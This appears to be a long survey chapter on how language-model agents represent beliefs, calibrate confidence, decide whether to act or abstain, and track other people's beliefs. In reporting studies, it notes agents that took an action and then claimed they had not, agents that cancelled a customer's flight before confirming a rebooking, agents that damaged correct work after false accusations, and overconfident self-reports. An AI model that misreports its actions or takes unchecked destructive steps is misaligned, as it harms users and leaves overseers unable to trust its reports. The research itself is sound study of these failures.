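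Li and colleagues also propose a filter that blocks updates that would change a belief a lot on weak evidence. On 1,013 cases from a deception test that uses images and text, a prototype cut the share of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses that another language model judged unsafe from 67.9% to 8.2%. It also cut the success rate of 400 attacks through tools and memory from 6.5% to zero. These figures suggest the filter prevents some unsafe behaviour, but they don't show whether the record helps anyone trace a false belief to its source.

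Better evidence for that comes from *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, which logs every change to its agents' credences. In one test, 20 easily persuaded agents with an average credence of 0.50 discussed a made-up policy, and in theory they should have settled near 0.50. With GPT-5.4 they did, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they settled at 0.15 and with Llama-4-Scout at 0.01. The log showed that the models shifted credences in one direction as they turned them into words and back, and that these small shifts added up. Without the log, the result would have looked like a real change of opinion.

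Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra layer can introduce its own errors and block legitimate updates. They also see a privacy risk, because a system that records which of a user's beliefs are easy to change would help anyone who wanted to change them.

### Whether the record drives the agent

A record of an agent's beliefs is a poor guide to the agent if it doesn't act on what it records. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' written plans and reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications that have no effect on the outcome.

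Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a gap between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. The researchers also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning to see which move it favoured and what it reported about the grid. The favoured move changed 682 times, but only 2.1% of those changes came with any report changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model typically settled on its move about halfway through its reasoning.

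This is weaker evidence against written records than it seems, because Okcu and colleagues asked for the reports separately, so the model could not read them when it chose its move. Text that the model could read had a large effect. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, it switched whenever it was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time even when it was at least 95% sure.

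A record of belief may change an agent's choices without improving its results. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's decoded beliefs into its prompt, its choices changed considerably, but its payoffs did not reliably improve. The best reply to those beliefs would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. But the models had to answer with a single letter, and reasoning might have helped them. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs better after it had reasoned than before.

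How much a record reveals also depends on what else the agent can read. In ABBEL and Agent-BRACE, the model chooses its action without seeing the history, so anything it uses from earlier steps has to come from the record. This is why a false memory in an ABBEL summary could ruin a whole game. An agent that also has its full transcript can ignore the record. To test whether the shop's agent uses its record, we could copy the session, change "fixed" to "not fixed" in the record, and see whether the agent goes back to work. If it stops anyway, it is relying on something else, perhaps the word "passed" earlier in its transcript.

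## Deciding whether to act, ask or decline

An explicit record might give the coding agent a credence of 0.67 that its fix works, but the agent still has to decide what to do. It can report the bug as fixed, look for more evidence, ask the developer, or admit it doesn't know.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and declining earns 0. If the agent is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × c on average. This is more than 0 only if

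p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75. At a confidence of 0.6, the expected value of answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the agent should decline.

The agent may also be able to ask the developer. If asking would settle the matter but lower its score by 0.2, the agent can ask, give the right answer and score 0.8. It should answer without asking only if its confidence is above 0.95, because below that point the expected score from answering is less than 0.8.

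More generally, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the agent's best choice after getting it, minus the expected value of its best choice now. The information is worth getting if this difference is greater than what the agent gives up to get it. With c = 3 and a credence of 0.67, the shop's agent should not yet report a fix. If it runs the flaky test again, the test has a 5/6 chance of passing. A pass would raise the agent's credence to 0.8 and give the report an expected value of 0.2. If the test fails, the agent makes no claim and earns 0. The second run is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.2, or about 0.17.

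Information that can't change the choice is worth nothing. With c = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the agent would decline whether or not the second run passed. But three more passes would raise its credence to 0.94, and a plan to run the test three more times is worth 0.29. An agent that considers only the next run would decline too soon.

An agent's mistakes are usually more serious than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but an agent's action changes something outside the conversation, and an early irreversible step limits every later correction.

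### Calibration

The rule only works if the agent's confidence matches its chance of being right. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on research mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They later excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or their statements were faulty. The model then worked on the problems for almost three weeks.

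| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The last two columns would match for a calibrated model. Solving nine problems was impressive, but this model had forecast about 54. Part of the error probably comes from letting the model choose the problems, since a list chosen because the problems look solvable will include many that aren't.

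The probabilities were still useful for ranking. When a problem the model solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher probability 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model can also be well calibrated but unable to rank questions. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which questions to decline.

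### What models know about their own accuracy

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, which also worked fairly well. The researchers also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew an answer before proposing one. These estimates rose, as they should, when the context contained a relevant source, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

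Some recent models do well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the average Brier score, where lower is better and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. The score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so strong models have an advantage.

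Newer models are not always better calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. In one condition, those answers averaged 98.5% stated confidence, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition.

Agents are worse at judging long pieces of their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted success on 77%. The agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though they had less information before starting. Calibration was best when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs. The shop's agent should perhaps ask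 itself what is wrong with its fix rather than whether it works.

### How training changes calibration

Training for helpfulness seems to make models overconfident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared training stages in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. After training on preferences between answers, the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about nine percentage points higher than at the previous stage. Part of the increase may come from training making the probabilities too extreme overall, because Kadavath and colleagues had found that adjusting one number, the temperature, largely corrected the probabilities of models trained on human feedback.

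Training for reasoning can have a similar effect. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards are systematically overconfident. These rewards are the same whether the model was sure or guessing, so *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a reward based on the Brier score. If a model is right 60% of the time on a type of problem, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 0.6 and 0.33 when it states 0.9, so it does better by stating its actual accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that its method improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code, which suggests that the reward, not the reasoning, causes the overconfidence.

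More reasoning when answering can help. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort (lower is better). But on long, specialised agent tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that reasoning barely changed how much agents overestimated their results.

### Whether grading rewards guessing

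In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the rule above, this means c = 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

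"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains separately where the errors come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper's argument about grading is meant to explain why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know".

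"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions, along with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for wrong answers. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9. The same model could then score best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds t.

A benchmark measures a model after training, but its scoring rule can still affect what the model learns, because developers train with benchmarks in mind. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, explains that its developers generated training examples with the prompt from AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. They kept only examples in which the model was fully correct or declined.

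Scores on that test have also risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs it, reported in November that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. It later reported a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra. The rise fits the argument about incentives, but models also know more than they did. In the same later results, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, which suggests that a model can do well on that measure by declining most questions.

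A more serious objection is that rewarding "I don't know" may make a model more cautious without making it better at recognizing what it doesn't know. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to decline when the documents they retrieve don't contain the answer. For the 3-billion-weight version of one such model, Trust-Align, accuracy on answerable questions was 22.7%, down from 49.1% for the original model. On the questions it still attempted, it was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the original. The fine-tuning made it decline more often but barely improved its ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong.

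Moon's results raise doubts about stating a penalty in the prompt as a remedy for guessing. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75, the small open models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai's group declined more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that declines everything. Kalai and colleagues are probably right that grading without penalties encourages guessing. But stating a penalty in the prompt is not enough to stop it, so models may also need training under varied penalties.

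### Declining impossible tasks

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, many with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often answer problems that can't be solved, even though their internal states indicate this.

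*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to agents with tools, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or contradictory records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

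Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini was better on tasks it should do, handling 90.5% of them to Opus's 76.5%, while Opus was better on tasks it should decline, handling 79.0% to Gemini's 65.4%. Across all the models, conflicting evidence caused the most trouble and missing tools the least.

Under the threshold rule, agents should be more careful when an action would change something, because mistakes then do more harm. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. Models correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed the environment and 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before finding out they could not book the new one. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed it had not.

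### Asking and checking

Agents differ greatly in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks that had missing information, and they could use a tool to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Asking often doesn't help if an agent asks the wrong questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left out some facts that would change the best plan and some that would not. The models' initial plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. Their questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. An agent that chose its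 questions by the value of information would have asked almost exclusively about the facts that mattered.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting does not fix this, since models either asked about every request or asked vague questions. They instead trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. This reward resembles the value of information, but a reply can make an answer more probable without changing what the agent ought to do.

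Developers can also make an agent check before it acts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied over-correction, in which agents damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. It tested a gate that blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. False confessions fell less, so the gate mostly worked by stopping agents that still confessed from damaging the work.

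### Bad confidence or failure to act on it

An agent that wrongly goes ahead may be overconfident, or it may have suitable doubts and ignore them. The strict experiments show both.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models act on their confidence to some extent. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. The measured confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline much better than the questions' difficulty did. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the activations from low to high confidence reduced the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%.

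GPT-4o also declined more often when the instructions set a higher threshold, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time even when the threshold was 46%. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* were not cautious enough and kept answering under heavy penalties. Different prompts may explain much of this difference, since Moon found that wording had a far larger effect than the stated threshold on how often models declined.

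*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also shows roughly how much of the models' loss comes from poor decisions and how much from overconfidence. On a very difficult exam with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored well below the 0 they would have got by declining every question. The researchers then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide. This removed 40% of the loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly all of it for GPT-5 nano, with the other models in between. The rule can't lose on average if confidence is calibrated, so the remaining loss comes from overconfidence. GPT-5 nano's result is less impressive than it looks, because its average confidence was so low that the rule probably made it decline almost everything.

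Moon separated the two failures more directly by telling the small models the probability that their answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Newer and larger models may do better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence more closely than those of earlier models.

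When Liu and colleagues' agents failed to stop for a problem that arose during a long task, they had already read about it in a tool result 74% of the time, so better evidence would not have helped in those cases. But Kaddour and colleagues' agents expected to succeed more than three times as often as they did, so they would make bad decisions even if they followed the threshold rule perfectly.

A harness can partly correct for both faults by adjusting the agent's stated confidence to match its past record and applying the threshold itself. If fixes that the shop's agent rates at 0.9 have worked 60% of the time, the harness would treat the next 0.9 as 0.6 and require more tests. But the record has to come from similar work. When Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set, this worked less well than giving the models the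 option to write "I abstain".

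## How models handle the words "know" and "believe"

An agent has to manage its own beliefs and also keep track of what people know and believe, which it learns mostly from what they write. If the developer tells the coding agent, "Ana knows that the payment test is flaky," the agent can infer that the test is flaky. It can't infer this from "Ana believes that the payment test is flaky," although Ana's opinion may be some evidence. If the developer writes, "I believe that the test is flaky," the agent should accept that the developer believes this, assuming the developer is sincere, even if the test is reliable.

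Axiom T, which says that whatever an agent knows is true, captures only part of how "know" works in ordinary language. Someone who says "Ana doesn't know that the test is flaky" or asks "Does Ana know that the test is flaky?" normally takes it for granted that the test is flaky, but not if they use "believe" instead. A competent reader therefore has to notice which verb a speaker used, and to separate whether something is true from whether somebody believes it.

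### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced a test of these skills, called KaBLE, in *Belief in the Machine*. They collected 1,000 statements on ten subjects, half of them true and half made false by changing a detail. They put each statement into 13 templates, which gave 13,000 questions. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

The table shows the main templates, with p standing for the false statement "cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis".

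| What the question tests | Question | Accepted answer when p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | Is it true that p? | No or undeterminable |
| Checking a fact the user believes | I believe that p. Is it true that p? | No or undeterminable |
| Checking a fact the user claims to know | I know that p. Is it true that p? | None specified |
| Confirming the user's belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
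| Confirming someone else's belief | James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes |
| Telling two people apart | James believes that p, but Mary doesn't. Does James believe it? | Yes |
| Knowledge about knowledge | James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | None specified |

In November 2025 the same researchers published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The models had most trouble confirming that a user held a false belief. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, GPT-4o confirmed that users held a belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, the rates were over 90% and 14.4%. The models often corrected the claim when they should have confirmed that the user believed it.

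Newer models, meaning GPT-4o and those released after it, correctly confirmed that a third person (James or Mary) held a false belief 95% of the time, but did so only 62.6% of the time when the belief was the user's. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares these models with older ones. When a third person's belief was false instead of true, accuracy fell by 15.5% for older models and 1.6% for newer ones. Models improved much less on the user's own beliefs. Older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and newer models were 34.3% less likely.

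Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. When the question was "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, even though the researchers accepted both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct. Answering "no" is not justified, even though "really" may suggest that the user is having second thoughts.

### Whether models treat "know" as factive

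KaBLE is less informative about "know". If p is true, a model can answer "I know that p. Is it true that p?" by recalling that p is true, and may ignore the word "know". If p is false, two replies are sensible. The model can accept the user's claim and answer "yes", or it can answer that p is false and that the user therefore doesn't know it. This is presumably why Suzgun and colleagues specify no correct answer.

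Their earlier results for 15 models offer some indirect evidence. The models accepted 92.1% of true statements introduced by "I know" and 85.7% of those without any such phrase. The researchers see this as a sign that models rely too much on surface cues, but a reader who understood "know" perfectly would also be more inclined to accept a statement that somebody claimed to know.

The models' explanations are better evidence of a problem. Dolan reports that models rarely pointed out the contradiction when someone claimed to know something false. Given "James knows that Mary knows that p", they sometimes correctly argued that p must be true because knowledge implies truth, but at other times dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

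There is better evidence that models treat "believe" as weaker than a plain statement. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 small and medium-sized models false claims in 19 different forms and checked whether the models then accepted them. Reports of belief, such as "My professor believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive forms, along with claims that something "might" be so. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, possibly because of their commanding tone. "Remember that" also normally implies that what follows is true, but other sentences that took the false claim for granted were not especially persuasive.

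Models also seem to respond to the doubt that "thinks" can imply. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character named John when the text said "John thinks" than when it only described where he looked.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated KaBLE's question about the user's own belief with 18 expressions in place of "believe". They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The right answer was always "yes", because the question repeated what the user had just said.

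With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. Across phrasings, this gap ranged from +50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 for "I seriously doubt". The +50 figure is a little misleading, because "remember" is arguably factive, meaning that people can only remember things that are true. One of the false claims was that the First Crusade set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhists. Nobody can remember that, so a model that answers "no" may be using the word correctly. This explanation doesn't apply to "I am certain", which had a gap of 49 points, because people can be certain of falsehoods.

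The models also differed greatly. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%. In Qwen 3.5, the newest of the three families, the 27B model confirmed 85% and the other three models confirmed between 28% and 35%. The problem therefore persists in some newer models, while some older ones barely had it. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so it is unclear how the most capable current systems would do.

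To find out what was going wrong, they had another language model classify 9,000 samples of the models' written reasoning. In 42.9% of them, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, the model answered correctly in 25.1% of these samples, compared with 75.8% of the rest. For example, when a user asked only whether they supposed the Crusade claim, Gemma 3 12B explained that the claim was wrong about both the pope and the Buddhists, and concluded that the answer was "no".

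Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. The model is asked whether the user believes a claim, but it answers whether the claim is true. To test whether fact-checking causes the errors it correlates with, they added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
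|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions included the phrase "the user's stated belief", which identified what the question was about. For the four verbs in the first row, forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy by 32.4 points, while permitting it raised accuracy by 8.5. That phrase alone therefore can't account for most of the improvement from forbidding fact-checking.

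With "seriously doubt", models answered "yes" to 54.4% of true claims and 69.1% of false ones. This suggests a small correction to the diagnosis, because models that simply reported whether the claim was true would say "yes" more often to true claims. The pattern makes sense if they were answering "Am I right?", since a person who doubts a true claim is wrong and a person who doubts a false one is right. With "believe", "Is it true?" and "Am I right?" have the same answer.

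### What the models attend to

Nguyen and Salim also looked for signs of fact-checking inside the models. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token as it processes a later one. Just before answering, all ten models gave more attention to the false claim in questions they then got wrong than in questions they got right. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten, and remained so after the researchers allowed for the length of the claim.

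They then weakened the model's attention to the claim when it produced its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted 2 from the relevant attention scores, which cuts the weight of the claim's tokens relative to the others to about 14% of its original value. The model's accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the same kind of false claim was true, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, which suggests that the improvement did not come merely from a greater tendency to say "yes".

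The method worked only in that model. Eight of the others changed by about one point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse. The diagnosis could still be right, because the rest of the prompt could still carry information about the claim to the answer. But the evidence for task confusion comes mainly from the instructions, with some support from attention in one model.

### Misunderstanding, misreading or habit

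The results don't suggest that the larger models fail to understand "believe". The newer models in the 24-model study handled the word well when the believer was James, and one sentence of instruction corrected most of the errors in Nguyen and Salim's study. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, may be different. It confirmed only 41% of users' true beliefs, so it may not have followed the question at all.

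Misreading the question is a more plausible explanation. "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is a strange question, because the user has just given the answer. A helpful reader might guess that the user wants to know whether p is true. The question about James is equally strange, but a user who wants to check their own belief has less reason to ask about James's.

However, misreading may not explain everything. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, the senior author of the KaBLE study, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The question is clearly about his belief, but Zou says the model still won't acknowledge it and instead explains that it is a myth. This is an illustration, not a measured result, but if it held up in a proper test, it would suggest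 a tendency to correct users.

Such a habit would explain why models treat "I" and "James" differently, and it would fit another of Nguyen and Salim's results. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. At 100% confidence it fell by 18 to 48 points, perhaps because a user who is completely sure of something false seems most in need of correction. This fault is in a sense the opposite of yielding to a user's pressure. Dolan reports that the researchers suspect it comes from training that puts factual accuracy and helpfulness first.

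Models probably answer the wrong question because they have a habit of correcting users. KaBLE's multiple-choice format makes the habit look worse than it would be in conversation, because a model that can choose only one answer can't both acknowledge a belief and correct it. In conversation, if a developer says, "I believe the retry limit is five," but the settings file sets it to three, a good agent would mention both numbers. A fairer test would be a task that requires the model to use the user's belief, such as writing a note to a colleague that explains why the developer chose five.

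Newer models also have some grasp of the link between saying something and believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves can be true, but it is absurd to assert them together, because asserting that the gate is closed implies that you believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this puzzle famous. All the models except Haiku with reasoning rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was only reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence more often, by 40 points without reasoning and 53 with it.

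But the models may have been applying a rule they had learned about these sentences. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers also asked the models what a speaker would say in various situations and, separately, which situations might lead a speaker to say a given sentence. In one situation, a woman has good evidence that something is true but still believes it is false. Most models predicted that she would simply say it was false. Yet when they read "It's true, but I don't believe it", they counted her situation as one that might have led to it. A reader who understood the sentence by imagining the speaker would give consistent answers to the two questions. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison only for models, so people might be inconsistent here too.

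### Why this does not settle whether models have beliefs

A high score on KaBLE's questions about belief would not show that a model has beliefs. A program a few lines long could correctly answer every question about the user's belief by checking whether the words after "Do I believe that" match the words after "I believe that".

A low score would not show that a model lacks beliefs either. Young children seem to believe that there is milk in the fridge before they can use the word "believe", and animals that never learn a word seem to have beliefs too. Using "believe" correctly requires an ability to talk about beliefs, and something can have beliefs without that ability.

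If anything, the mistakes are slight evidence that models do have something like beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that we can predict what an assistant such as ChatGPT will say by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and that the best explanation of this success is that it has something like them. We could predict many of DeepSeek R1's wrong answers by supposing that it believes knuckle-cracking is harmless and wants to correct the user. But we would get the same answers from a system that stores this fact and has learned to contradict any sentence that conflicts with it. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether the model also uses the fact when there is no mistake to correct, such as when it advises a pianist with sore hands.

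## How models track what other people believe

Each KaBLE question states what somebody believes, and the model has to report that belief. People rarely state their beliefs, so an agent usually has to work them out from what each person has seen and heard. If Ben went on leave before Ana changed a retry limit from five to three, the coding agent should expect Ben to keep writing code for a limit of five. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and use them to predict behaviour.

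### The false-belief test

In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child taking the test must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket.

Anne has to move the marble because otherwise a child could correctly say where Sally thinks it is just by saying where it is, without considering Sally's beliefs. A careful test also includes stories in which Sally watches the move, since a child who always named the first hiding place would otherwise pass. Other versions test beliefs about what a container holds instead of where an object is. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of such tests for language models, describes a familiar container with something unexpected inside and a person who has never opened it.

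Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that large language models could pass false-belief tests, which check whether they can tell when someone believes something untrue. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the study, so that models could not rely on memorised stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman replied in the same year by making small changes to the stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label believes there is chocolate inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it held chocolate, although the person could now see the popcorn.

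In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on the same set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Its answers to follow-up questions suggested that it could infer the speaker's ignorance but tended not to commit to that conclusion.

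### Beliefs about beliefs

Harder tests involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both see that the retry limit is five, Ben leaves, and Ana changes it to three. Ana thinks the limit is three, and she thinks that Ben thinks it is five. But if Ben had stayed and watched, a model could correctly answer "What does Ana think Ben thinks the limit is?" by reporting the current limit, without tracking either person's beliefs.

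*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a measure called effective order. For a question about a chain of k people, let s₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person thinks, s₂ the latest event that settles what the first thinks the second thinks, and so on. The effective order is the number of different events among s₁, …, sₖ. It is 2 if Ben leaves and 1 if he stays. On the older Hi-ToM benchmark, only 3 of the 120 questions about four-person chains had an effective order of 4. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location.

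You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every link in the chain depends on a different event. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, and gave some of the questions to 20 people.

| People in the chain | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 73.5% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
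| 3 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.9% | 11.7% |

The human participants read only three stories and could not look back at them, while the models had the text in their context. With extended reasoning, the models averaged 60.5% on chains of four and 57.9% on chains of five.

The answer format mattered too. On 900 questions that included easier controls, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 34% of the time when it answered in its own words and 92% of the time when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol barely improved, from 55% to 58%. Options let a model rule out wrong answers, but the wrong options here could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter questions, which are harder to rule out. Claude's score in its own words therefore probably understates what it can work out.

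The models made many of their mistakes by stopping too early in the chain. When the chain had four people, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3-32B's were correct answers to a shorter question. You et al. confirmed this by blocking the models' attention to individual paragraphs. When a model had wrongly answered a shorter question, blocking the paragraph that settled that question usually had the largest effect on its answer, and blocking the paragraph it needed for the full question had almost no effect.

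### Finding a character's belief in the activations

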